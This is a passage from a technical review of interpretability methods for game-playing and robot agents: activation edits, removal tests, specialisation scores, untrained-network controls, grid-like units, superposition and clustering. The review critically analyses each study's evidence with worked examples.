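The cheese's location made a clear difference only for the cheese channels, but most of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) appeared even when the location stayed the same. Mini and colleagues describe the result as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only location. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves.

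In one experiment, the researchers set the activation at one position in channel 55's grid to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when this meant ignoring real cheese. They chose 5.5 for its effect after trying different values on one maze, not to match the activation that cheese produces.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route:

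P = (p_1·p_2·…·p_n)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647, and setting one position to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. The agent could still have reached far fewer than two thirds of its targets. Suppose a route has ten steps, and the agent makes the right move with probability 0.95 at nine of them and 0.02 at a junction. P is then 0.65, but the agent follows the whole route only about 1 per cent of the time.

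The edits raised P above its level in the unedited agent, but success became less likely the further a target lay from the route to the top-right corner, so the edits worked best where the agent already tended to go. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. Another possibility is that raising one activation per channel poorly reproduces the pattern that cheese produces.

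Since the mazes contained no cheese, the edited activation must have been enough to attract the agent. Channel 55 might represent where the cheese is, with later layers using that location to determine the agent's action, or it might already represent how strongly the agent should be drawn to a place. Either would explain why the agent follows the edit.

### Edits that work in only one direction

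Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations at the start of a maze with the cheese (A_cheese) and without it (A_none), and added a multiple of the difference at every step:

new activation = old activation + α·(A_cheese − A_none)

With α = −1, the agent became much less likely to head for the cheese in a test on 100 mazes, and it often moved as if the cheese were hidden. At the starting square it must do so, because subtracting the difference from A_cheese gives exactly A_none. The result is informative because the same difference also worked at other squares and, in one example, in a different maze with the cheese in the same place.

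With α = +1, the edit did not make the agent more likely to seek the cheese. A similar edit for the top-right corner had the opposite asymmetry. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The cheese edit may have failed at α = +1 because the agent had already registered the real cheese, so a stronger signal made no difference. These results show that an edit that weakens a behaviour does not necessarily strengthen it when reversed.

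### One set of channels for several goals

In 2026, researchers at the University of Cape Town extended this approach to an agent with several goals. In the game Heist, the agent must collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks, then reach a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers and looked for differences between its targets.

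They used one route through a T-shaped maze. At each step, they gave the network four versions of the picture, which differed only in the object at the end of the route, and averaged each channel's grid of activations. In the later layers, the same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels, rather than each object having its own channels. The four curves of activation along the route had nearly the same shape, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the later layers.

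A specialisation score could easily label such channels as specialised. Take a channel with these activations over four steps:

| Target | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue key | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Green key | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Red key | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Gem | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

The correlation between any two rows is 1, because differences in level don't affect correlation. The score averages over the steps, so it reflects only the level and not the shared shape. Based on the score, this would be a blue-key channel. The channel is selective, and anyone who knows the step can read the target from it without error. But the activations don't support what the label "blue-key channel" suggests, which is that the channel is idle when the target is the gem and that removing it would harm only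 the search for the blue key.

The correlations are high partly because the agent moves along the same route in all four versions, so any response to its position makes the curves more alike.

Sharing is also not universal, even within this network. In the first layer, five channels could each identify the blue key with over 90 per cent accuracy, five could identify the red key and three the gem. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for the box-pushing game Sokoban with channels that each stand for one direction. High activation at a location means a box there will move in that channel's direction.

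### Redirecting the agent with a uniform offset

If the level of activation indicates the target, shifting the level might change the target. The Cape Town researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with a different object in each arm and no locks. Without edits, the agent collected the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. When they added 4.8 to every activation in a late layer, it went for the green key in 94 per cent of runs. When they subtracted 5.8, it went for the red key in 52 per cent. In the second layer, adding 0.30 sent it to the red key in 75 per cent of runs. They found these values by trying many offsets, and could not easily predict which offset would lead to which object.

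The arithmetic allows another explanation besides a code based on level. Many of the recorded numbers are negative, so they are apparently weighted sums from before the ReLU. Adding c to such a sum is the same as raising the channel's constant:

(w·x + b) + c = w·x + (b + c)

With c = 4.8, a sum of −3 becomes 1.8, where the ReLU would otherwise have turned it into 0, and a sum of 2 becomes 6.8. The offset therefore switches on channels all over the picture, whatever they respond to. The experiment shows that the agent's choice of target is easy to change, but it is weak evidence that the network normally makes this choice by level.

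The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit. The average activation in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. A positive offset would then imitate a later stage of the game, which fits the switch from the blue key to the green one. The researchers are unsure why a negative offset leads to the red key. If a ReLU follows directly, it turns both −12.6 and −0.8 into 0, so a rise matters only at positions where it brings the activation above zero.

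In a further test, the researchers set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, and the agent always went to the remaining arm. Zero is within the normal range, so this test is better evidence about ordinary play than the offsets are. When the researchers moved the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the edited regions, whichever object they contained, so the edit acted on places rather than particular objects. But zeroing a region also erases any positive activations there, which might mark an open path or an object, so the agent may have avoided these arms because the later layers processed them as empty.

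Setting a single position in one channel to various values often redirected the agent, but most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations.

### Steering cars and robots through single units

In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) wanted to let people steer a trained agent without retraining it. They took the idea for their method from experiments in which electrically stimulating a monkey's motor cortex made it move. Their agents control simulated cars and walking robots, and receive measurements such as speed and joint angles instead of images.

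The method has four steps:

1. Record every unit and every property of the movement, such as speed or turning rate, over five episodes.
2. Compute a spectrogram of each recording, which shows how strong each frequency is over time.
3. For each property of the movement, choose the unit with the most similar spectrogram.
4. When a person presses a key, set the chosen unit to a fixed value.

The measure of similarity in step 3 is the distance between two spectrograms, where a smaller distance means a better match:

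D = ‖SG(unit) − SG(movement)‖

As written, this comparison depends on amplitude as well as rhythm. A unit with the same rhythm as the movement but twice the amplitude has a spectrogram four times as large. In a walking robot, many units probably share the rhythm of the steps, so several may match a movement almost equally well.

The spectrograms leave out phase, so they don't show whether the unit rises or falls as the movement increases. Li and colleagues therefore measure the average phase difference p at the movement's dominant frequency and set the unit to:

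v = c·(1 − |2p|/π)

The part in brackets is 1 if the two rise together, −1 if one rises as the other falls, and 0 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. They usually found the strength c by trying values and watching the behaviour. Most of the driving agents used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, so a setting outside this range could not occur in normal play.

In the driving experiment, the agents trained on 50 maps with light traffic. The test used 20 new maps with about three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. The human driver could brake by lowering the activation of the unit matched to speed, or change lanes by editing the unit matched to distance from the roadside. The table gives averages for the PPO agents and for human drivers. Each collision adds 1 to the collision cost for every step it lasts.

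| Who drives | Maps completed | Collision cost per map | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 75% | 3.37 | none |
| Agent, with a human taking over the controls | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Agent, with a human activating units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Human alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

The edits produced useful manoeuvres. A couple of key presses made the car brake while staying in its lane, so the rest of the network must have kept steering. But the human driver decided when to brake or change lanes, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the units alone.

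A four-legged robot that could not see obstacles gave a similar result. On a course with trees, it covered a distance of 6.55 on its own and 16.94 when a person steered it by editing its units' activations. An agent trained on this course with a camera covered 18.64.

These comparisons do not show whether the matched units control the car better than random units would, because no condition has the keys activate random units. Li and colleagues' standard driving network has only 512 hidden units, so one could stimulate each in proportion to how much its activation normally varies and measure the change in speed. The matching method would gain support if the matched unit had one of the largest effects. If dozens of units slowed the car just as well, the method would have found a usable way to control speed, but not the part of the network dedicated to it.

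In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested precision by linking a robot's turning unit to a feedback controller, which adjusts the unit's value until the robot faces the right way. The robot followed changes of direction about as accurately as it did with normal turning commands, though it responded slightly more slowly. But feedback can compensate for a poorly chosen unit, because the controller can keep adjusting until the heading is correct, as long as raising the unit's value reliably turns the robot one way and lowering it turns the robot the other way.

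Li and colleagues also tracked their matched driving units during training. The match between one unit and the car's speed improved as the agent's success rate rose, which they interpreted as the unit specialising in speed. However, they had chosen the unit because it matched best at the end of training, so its match would probably have been worse earlier even if it had varied at random.

### Protecting units that go with success

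Researchers can also protect selected units from change while the agent learns something new. *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this with units it calls RL skill neurons. Networks tend to forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones, and the method is meant to prevent this.

The score compares a unit with its own average. At each step, it checks whether the unit's activation is above that average and whether the agent is doing better than its own average. Success on the task measures how well the agent is doing in simulated robot-arm tasks, and the episode's return does so in Atari games. Acc is the share of steps on which the two answers agree, and the score is:

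Score = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

A unit scores 1 if its activation is always above its average when the agent does well and below it otherwise, or if it shows the opposite pattern.

The score expected by chance depends on how often the agent succeeds and how often the unit is above its average, so it is not always 0.5. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90 per cent of steps, and a unit unrelated to success is above its average on 90 per cent of steps. The two agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of steps, so the unit scores 0.82. An unrelated unit that is above its average half of the time scores 0.5. The ranking may therefore favour units with lopsided activity.

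A unit can also score highly without helping to cause success. In the drawer-opening task, the robot's observations include the position of the object it has to move, so a unit that only responds to the drawer being open would predict success very well.

After each task, the method selects the highest-scoring units, with a share of 20 per cent working best in the paper's test. While the agent learns the next task, it multiplies changes to these units' incoming weights by:

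0.2·(1 − Score)

A unit with a score of 0.9 therefore learns at 2 per cent of the normal rate. All other units learn normally. The protection is incomplete because earlier units can still change what a protected unit receives, and later units can change how they use its output. The method also replays stored data from previous tasks in every tenth training update.

In the main tests, an agent alternated between two robot-arm tasks. Forgetting was measured as the average drop from the agent's best earlier success on a task after it trained on another. It was between 0.07 and 0.18 with the full method, compared with 0.80 to 0.89 with elastic weight consolidation, an established method that slows learning in weights important for old tasks. With four alternating tasks, the full method's forgetting was higher (0.34 and 0.48). In Atari, it was low for Pong and Bowling (0.05) but substantial for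 Bank Heist and Alien (0.65).

These comparisons don't separate protection from replay. Other experiments in the paper do, and combining their results gives a better picture:

| Tasks | Neither | Replay only | Full method with random units | Full method with scored units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and close a window | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Open and close a drawer | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
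| Press a button, open a window | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

Protecting the scored units reduced forgetting in all three pairs of tasks, while protecting random units made little difference compared with replay alone in two pairs and may have made forgetting worse in the third. This is good evidence that the benefit depends on which 20 per cent of the units are slowed down, although each figure comes from only three training runs and some varied widely between runs.

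This result is weaker evidence that the high-scoring units hold the skill. Random units will usually have lower scores, so they were less protected if the same formula set their learning rate. A unit with a score of 0.6 learns at 8 per cent of the normal rate, four times as fast as one with a score of 0.9. The high-scoring units may also have been more active, or concentrated in layers where protection matters more.

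The paper's comparison of the agent's two networks also complicates the idea of a stored skill. These agents have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates their value and is needed only for training. In all three pairs of tasks, applying the method to the critic alone led to less forgetting than applying it to the actor alone. The differences are uncertain, but the critic's units can't be carrying out a skill, because the trained agent acts without them. Protecting them must therefore help by changing how the actor learns.

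A better control would slow learning by the same factor in the scored units and in a set of comparison units. The two sets should match in layer and activation, as in a removal test, and also in how much their incoming weights change during training. If slowing the scored units still reduced forgetting more, the likely reason would be their connection with success. Researchers would then have to run the double test on the trained actor, with the old and new tasks as the two situations, to find out whether the scored units hold the skill.

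## What untrained networks and a known machine show

Researchers who record, remove or edit an agent's units have no independent account of what those units do, so if they wrongly conclude that a unit is dedicated to one situation, they may never find out. They can test their methods on a machine whose workings engineers fully understand, or on an untrained network.

### A processor without a Donkey Kong transistor

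Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, essentially the chip inside the Atari console whose games many of these agents play. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. The simulation gives access to all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, which are tiny switches. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, with nobody playing, and treated the three games as three behaviours.

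To remove a transistor, they forced its input high so that it stayed switched on. They then started each game and checked whether the console drew the first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

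The usual logic of a removal test implies that 186 transistors are dedicated to a single game. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders for binary digits, which any program can use. Disabling a transistor might break an instruction that, of the tested games, only Donkey Kong uses before its first frame. Donkey Kong would then be the only tested game to stop, but any untested game that needs the same instruction at the start would stop too.

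The result therefore depends heavily on the number of games tested. If a third of all programs need a given transistor, the chance that disabling it stops exactly one of three randomly chosen games is 3 × ⅓ × (⅔)², or 44 per cent. With ten games, the chance is 9 per cent. Similarly, a unit that seems to matter only for "opponent in view" may also matter in several situations the researcher never labelled.

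The double test doesn't solve this problem. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the pair passes the test, even though neither transistor is specialised for a game. The result shows only that the two games depend on different parts of the chip.

Recording transistor activity was no more reliable. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on during the last 100 time steps and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a clear preference for one level, but none of the five they show is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

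### Does the comparison carry over to trained networks?

The chip was built for general use. Everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory, so no transistor could be dedicated to the game. An agent has no separate program, and its weights determine how it plays. Training adjusts those weights to one game, so it could well produce a unit dedicated to one situation.

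This is a good reason not to conclude from the chip that dedicated units are rare in agents. But it doesn't make the removal test trustworthy, because the test gave false positives for 186, or 5.3 per cent, of the chip's transistors. Suppose the same percentage of ordinary units in an agent would pass, along with every dedicated unit. If 10 per cent of the agent's units are dedicated, about two thirds of the units that pass are dedicated. If only 1 per cent are dedicated, 16 per cent of those that pass are. The reply that networks differ from chips is therefore a claim about how common dedicated units are, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

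The 5.3 per cent figure is unlikely to carry over to agents, whose false-positive rate could be lower or higher. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 44 per cent of cases, while agents often keep playing after losing a unit. The transistor test also measured only whether a game drew its first frame, whereas an agent's score would show partial damage.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, though they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain. They suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the processor repeated one mathematical operation at every step. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a fixed scene in which only one feature changes.

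### Selective units before any learning

Luo, Mok and Love's *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* examined networks that had never learned to navigate. Some had learned to recognise objects in photographs, and others still had their random starting weights. Luo and colleagues fed the networks images of a virtual laboratory, taken in 24 directions from each of 289 positions.

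They then searched for units resembling three types of cell known from animal brains:

- place cells, which are active in a particular part of a room
- head-direction cells, which are active when the animal faces a particular way
- border cells, which are active near a wall

Many units met the published criteria for these types, often for more than one, and the untrained networks contained such units too. A weighted sum of many units' activity could also estimate the camera's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall, at positions not used to fit it. The estimates from untrained networks were far better than guessing.

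A random ReLU unit can become selective simply because two situations look different. Take one frame from each situation and write its pixels as a list of numbers, x_A and x_B. A unit with weights w and no constant computes w·x_A for one frame and w·x_B for the other. If the weights are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the probability that one sum is positive and the other negative is:

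P = θ/π

where θ is the angle between the two lists. The ReLU turns the negative sum into zero, so the unit is active on one frame and silent on the other. With an angle of 36 degrees, this happens for 20 per cent of units, or about 102 in a layer of 512. On these two frames, each of them has a class selectivity index of 1, the highest possible. Another 40 per cent of the units are active on both frames, almost always to different degrees.

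If the frames within each situation look alike, roughly the same holds for the averages. In Pong, the angle between frames is small because most of the screen never changes. At an angle of 3.6 degrees, only about 10 of 512 random units would switch on or off between the two frames, and at zero degrees none would. A random network without memory can't be selective for anything that its current input doesn't reflect, such as an opponent who left the screen a minute ago.

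Training doesn't always increase the number of selective units. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined units that respond differently depending on how many objects an image contains. In a network trained to recognise objects, 9.6 per cent of the units in the last convolutional layer passed a statistical test for this, compared with 12.8 per cent when the weights were random. But the untrained units had response curves like those of number-selective neurons in monkeys only when the test used too few images, so some of their apparent selectivity was probably due to chance.

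Stricter definitions leave more room for learning to make a difference. *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells* (2019), a theoretical study of simplified neurons, calls a neuron selective if it responds to a single stimulus out of many. It puts the share of such neurons before learning at 37 per cent at most. A simple calculation gives the same limit. If a neuron responds to each of L stimuli independently with probability p, the chance that it responds to exactly one is:

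L·p·(1 − p)^(L−1)

This is highest when p = 1/L, and for large L the maximum is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. In a simulation with 48 sounds, the neurons responded to an average of 25 before learning and to just one afterwards. This study's learning rule differs from the one that trains game-playing agents, but the result shows why it is useful to compare the amount of selectivity before and after training.

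### The same scores on the agent before training

Any claim that training has produced selective units therefore needs a control: computing the same specialisation scores on the network before training. Researchers can do this cheaply in four steps:

1. Record frames from the trained agent's games and label them.
2. Create several copies of the network with fresh random weights.
3. Feed the recorded frames to each copy in their original order.
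4. Compute the scores with the same formula and compare their distributions.

The untrained copies should receive the trained agent's frames rather than play for themselves. An untrained agent that plays for itself sees different states, so a low score might only mean that it never got near an opponent. The score should also not depend on scale, because training can change the size of all activations.

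Suppose 90 of 512 units pass a cut-off in the trained agent, and between 75 and 100 pass in each of twenty untrained copies with random weights. Then training has not measurably increased the number of selective units, however the 90 are labelled. If only 10 to 20 pass in each copy, training must account for most of the 90.

The control also helps with the problem of selectivity for moves, because the random copies have no influence on the moves in the recording. If their units also respond differently to frames where the agent goes up and frames where it goes down, the difference must come from what is on the screen.

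Comparison with untrained networks tests where selectivity comes from, but not whether the agent uses it. Norton's Pong agents learned to play with random convolutional layers that stayed fixed during training, so an agent can make good use of units that were selective before training.

Luo and colleagues tested in a limited way whether the spatial units were needed. In one object-recognition network, they excluded the units with the highest spatial scores, then refitted the weighted sum to the rest. The estimates hardly got worse, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the fitted sum worsened the estimates more. The information is therefore widely duplicated, but an agent might still need its spatial units, because its later layers can't refit themselves when a researcher removes a unit.

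One reviewer made the related objection that estimating position is not the same as navigating. To show that spatial units have no special role, the reviewer argued, Luo and colleagues would have to let a network navigate and then remove those units. The same reviewer said that a null model is only useful with a quantitative comparison, in this case showing that cells in real brains are no more spatially selective than the units of these networks. Another noted that many of the brain's spatial cells keep working in the dark, which a purely visual network can't explain. Luo and colleagues replied that they were proposing a null hypothesis that researchers should rule out before giving a new type of cell a special role, not a model of the brain.

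The objections about brains seem justified. For game-playing agents, however, the quantitative comparison is easy, because an untrained copy of the same network is always available.

### Grid-like units and the choice of training targets

Grid cells are a harder case, because their pattern doesn't resemble anything on a screen. A grid cell in a rat's brain is active when the rat is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a triangular lattice. Many neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements.

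In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do path integration in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. Its inputs were speed and turning rate, and its training target at every step was the activity that simulated place and head-direction cells should have at the current position. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained one.

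In a layer of 512 units between the memory and the outputs, 129 units (25.2 per cent) had a significantly hexagonal pattern. When the researchers repeated the training 100 times, the average was 23 per cent. But training on the task produced no grid-like units without regularisation, such as randomly silencing half of this layer at each step.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argued that whether a network develops grid-like units depends more on design choices than on the task. They trained over 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, activation function and training targets. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit with a high grid score to count.

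The choice of target made the largest difference. No grid units appeared when the network had to output its coordinates, or when each simulated place cell had a simple bump of activity around its preferred location. They did appear with certain targets in which a ring of inhibition surrounds the bump. One such target subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one:

f(d) = α_E·exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I·exp(−d²/2σ_I²)

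Here d is the distance from the preferred location, σ_E and σ_I are the widths of the two bumps, and α_E and α_I are their heights. A simple bump consists mostly of slow variation across the arena. When the two bumps nearly cancel overall, the slow variation cancels, and the remaining variation is strongest at one wavelength. A network that builds its outputs from patterns of this wavelength can develop a lattice. If σ_I is twice σ_E and the two volumes are equal, the wavelength is about 6.5 times σ_E, so doubling both widths doubles the wavelength.

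This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that, in the networks that formed grids, the width of the target set the spacing. The spacing therefore can't count as a discovery about the task. But the wavelength argument doesn't guarantee a grid. In one dense search of settings that should have worked, only one of 1,086 runs clearly succeeded, and two repeats of it with only the random start changed did not.

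Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, had developed a theory in which these patterns form only if activations can't be negative and targets have a centre and a surround. In their reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, they disputed that grid cells are as fragile as Schaeffer and colleagues claimed. They argued that the simulations should be judged against the published theory, under which failures outside its conditions are expected. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration.

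Both sides accept that some targets produce grid units and others don't. They disagree mainly about whether the successful targets are a reasonable part of the task or build in the answer. Either view makes it harder to infer a unit's purpose from its selectivity, because learning path integration is not enough to produce grid units.

A network may not need to add up its movements over time to develop grid units. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), they appeared in a convolutional network that navigates by vision and has no memory, so it can't do this. The pattern was hexagonal only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each training step. At higher learning rates, square patterns appeared. This network's targets also imitated place cells, so they may again have contributed.

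The more recent *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) shows the same dependence on design. Changing one component of the model cut the number of grid units from 58 to 3, while place units appeared under nearly all settings. Lowering the required grid score from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the count from 58 to 542, although some of the additional units had distorted patterns.

It is also difficult to choose the right comparison for chance. Banino and colleagues compared each unit with versions of its own map with the active patches shuffled. According to Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, Sorscher and colleagues had criticised the earlier result because the hexagonal patterns were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise. Smoothing produces patches of similar size at similar distances, and some of the resulting patterns will look hexagonal by accident. A unit can therefore pass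 one test for chance and fail another. Sorscher and colleagues themselves defended the idea that path integration can lead to grid cells.

### Does the agent use its grid-like units?

An agent might depend on its grid-like units even if they result from a design choice. Banino and colleagues built their path-integration network into a larger agent that learned from rewards to find a hidden goal. A second recurrent network chooses the agent's moves. It receives the current activity of the layer containing the grid-like units, along with a stored copy of that layer's activity from the last visit to the goal.

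When the researchers replaced the stored copy with the activity from another place, the agent went straight to that place and circled it. Since this activity can occur in normal play, this is good evidence that the agent steers by the stored copy. But the replacement covered the whole layer, only 21.4 per cent of which was grid-like in this agent, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the grid-like units.

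For a more specific test, Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in the stored copy:

| Units silenced in the stored copy | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| A random quarter | 152.5 |
| Non-grid units with patchy activity | 151.7 |
| The most grid-like quarter | 126.1 |

Silencing the grid-like units did more harm than either comparison, so they seem to matter more than other units, but the difference is modest. Silencing them lowered the intact agent's score by 163 points, and silencing a random quarter of the units lowered it by about 137, so most of the loss doesn't depend on choosing grid-like units.

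The researchers suggest that the difference was modest because they had to train the agents with an incomplete stored copy. Silencing units without this preparation would probably have caused performance to collapse. The agents could therefore learn to cope with missing units, which may have hidden part of the grid units' contribution. This training also makes the intact agent's 289 an imperfect baseline. The comparison among the three damaged conditions is more reliable, and it supports a partial role for the grid-like units.

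Grid units can also appear in a network that relies on other units for path integration. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* describes a network that learned to track its position in three environments and developed hexagonal units during training. According to the study, a different group of units is responsible for path integration. Their joint activity traces out a doughnut-shaped surface, and the places where they are active shift together from one environment to another. Selecting units for high grid scores would therefore have picked out the hexagonal units instead of the ones responsible for path integration.

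## Whether single units are the right thing to score

Each specialisation score describes a single unit, so the scores can also miss information that units hold jointly. A layer can represent a situation clearly even if none of its units scores high for that situation, and a unit with a high score may respond to several situations.

### Reading a situation from two units

Take two units, A and B, that both respond to the brightness of the scene. The brightness s is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally often. The presence of an opponent shifts the two units slightly in opposite directions:

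| | Opponent in view | No opponent in view |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | s + 0.5 | s − 0.5 |
| Unit B | s − 0.5 | s + 0.5 |
| A − B | 1 | −1 |

Unit A has a mean of 5.5 with an opponent in view and 4.5 without. Its standard deviation within each situation is 2.83, so the means are about a third of a standard deviation apart. If both situations are equally common, the best threshold on A classifies 60 per cent of frames correctly, as does the best threshold on B. The difference A − B classifies every frame correctly because the brightness cancels out. A ReLU neuron in the next layer with weights of +1 and −1 would output 1 when an opponent is in view and 0 otherwise.

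The means have to differ at least slightly for this to work. If each unit had exactly the same mean in both situations, so would A − B, and no threshold on it could separate them perfectly. But the size of the difference still could. Suppose that exactly one of the units outputs 4 when an opponent is in view, and that otherwise both output 4 or both output 0, with the two possibilities equally likely in each situation. Both units then have a mean of 2 in both situations, but |A − B| is 4 with an opponent in view and 0 without. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute it:

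|A − B| = max(0, A − B) + max(0, B − A)

A specialisation score would miss this completely, and so would a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the two units.

### More features than units

A polysemantic unit responds to several things that seem unrelated. In this example, two units respond to three situations:

| Situation | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent in view | 4 | 0 |
| Door opening | 4 | 4 |
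| Flag stolen | 0 | 4 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 |

If each of the first three situations fills 5 per cent of frames and they never coincide, unit A has an overall mean of 0.4. It scores 3.6 for "opponent in view" and 3.6 for "door opening", so a researcher who had labelled only one of them would give the unit a misleading name. The next layer can still tell all three apart:

- opponent in view: max(0, A − B)
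- door opening: max(0, A + B − 4)
- flag stolen: max(0, B − A)

This arrangement is an example of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network representing more features than its activation space has dimensions, with each feature represented at least approximately as a linear direction. A feature here is a property of the input, and its direction is the pattern of activations that represents it. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, so three features must overlap.

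The overlap causes errors when features coincide. If an opponent appears while the flag is stolen, the activations sum to 4 and 4, and the next layer responds as if a door were opening. If the two situations are independent and each occurs in 5 per cent of frames, they coincide in 0.25 per cent; if each occurs in half of the frames, they coincide in a quarter. Superposition is therefore most useful for rare features.

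It also complicates removal tests. If unit A is zeroed, the next layer receives no signal for the opponent, and it receives the signal for a stolen flag when a door opens. The test would find damage in both situations without showing that the unit is dedicated to either.

Superposition makes some units polysemantic, but units can be polysemantic without it. The first example has two units and only two features, brightness and the opponent, yet each unit responds to both.

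### Clusters of game frames

Researchers can group game states by the activity of a whole layer instead of scoring single units. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) did this in *Graying the black box* for DQNs that play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, they stored the last hidden layer's activations in 120,000 states. They then used t-SNE to place the states on a two-dimensional map, where states with similar activations tend to be neighbours, and coloured the map by features such as the position of the ball.

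The Breakout agent had learned to dig a tunnel through the left side of the bricks so that the ball could bounce above them. Three clusters contained the states in which it was digging, and the clusters differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered one of these clusters, it stayed among the three until the tunnel was open. In Seaquest, the clusters differed mainly in how much oxygen was left and whether the agent had picked up a diver.

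This method doesn't require labels, so it can reveal situations that nobody thought to label. One Breakout cluster contained states in which a bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent gave these states high values, as it did when the tunnel was open. Zahavy and colleagues take this as evidence that the network's representation is based on the game's dynamics and not only on pixels. The high values fit this explanation, but the states may also have formed a cluster because they look alike.

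A cluster map doesn't show which units are responsible for the clusters. Researchers would need the same map for an untrained copy of the network to find out whether training produced them. Value could also explain clusters in the last hidden layer, since the DQN computes its action values directly from that layer's activations.

### Combinations of channels in CoinRun

Researchers can also look for combinations of units that matter for an agent's output. In 2020, one group did this for a PPO agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They estimated how much each activation in a 32-channel layer contributed to the value estimate, then broke these contributions down into a few patterns, each with one non-negative weight per channel. The patterns corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

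Most of the patterns were close to single channels, so scoring channels one at a time would have missed little in this layer. However, patterns that can't have negative weights are more likely to be close to single channels.

Even so, the coin pattern was polysemantic. The game shows the agent's speed as the shade of a small square in the top left corner of the screen, and the pattern also responded when this square was white, which means full speed to the right. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers can use position to distinguish the two. Averaging the grid into one number, as is usually done before computing a specialisation score, would discard this information about position.

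To test the patterns, the researchers changed the next layer's weights so that the buzzsaw pattern could no longer affect it. The agent then lost 12.76 per cent of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. The edited agent must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

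Two researchers judged how interpretable the patterns were in agents trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they found 20 per cent interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84 per cent after 100,000. They could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, so the group treats these figures as illustrative. If the trend is real, a finding about single channels in one agent may not hold for another agent with the same network architecture but less varied training.

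### Sparse autoencoders on Ms. Pac-Man agents

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders, mentioned earlier for language models, on game agents. These networks approximate a layer's activations by a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_n·d_n

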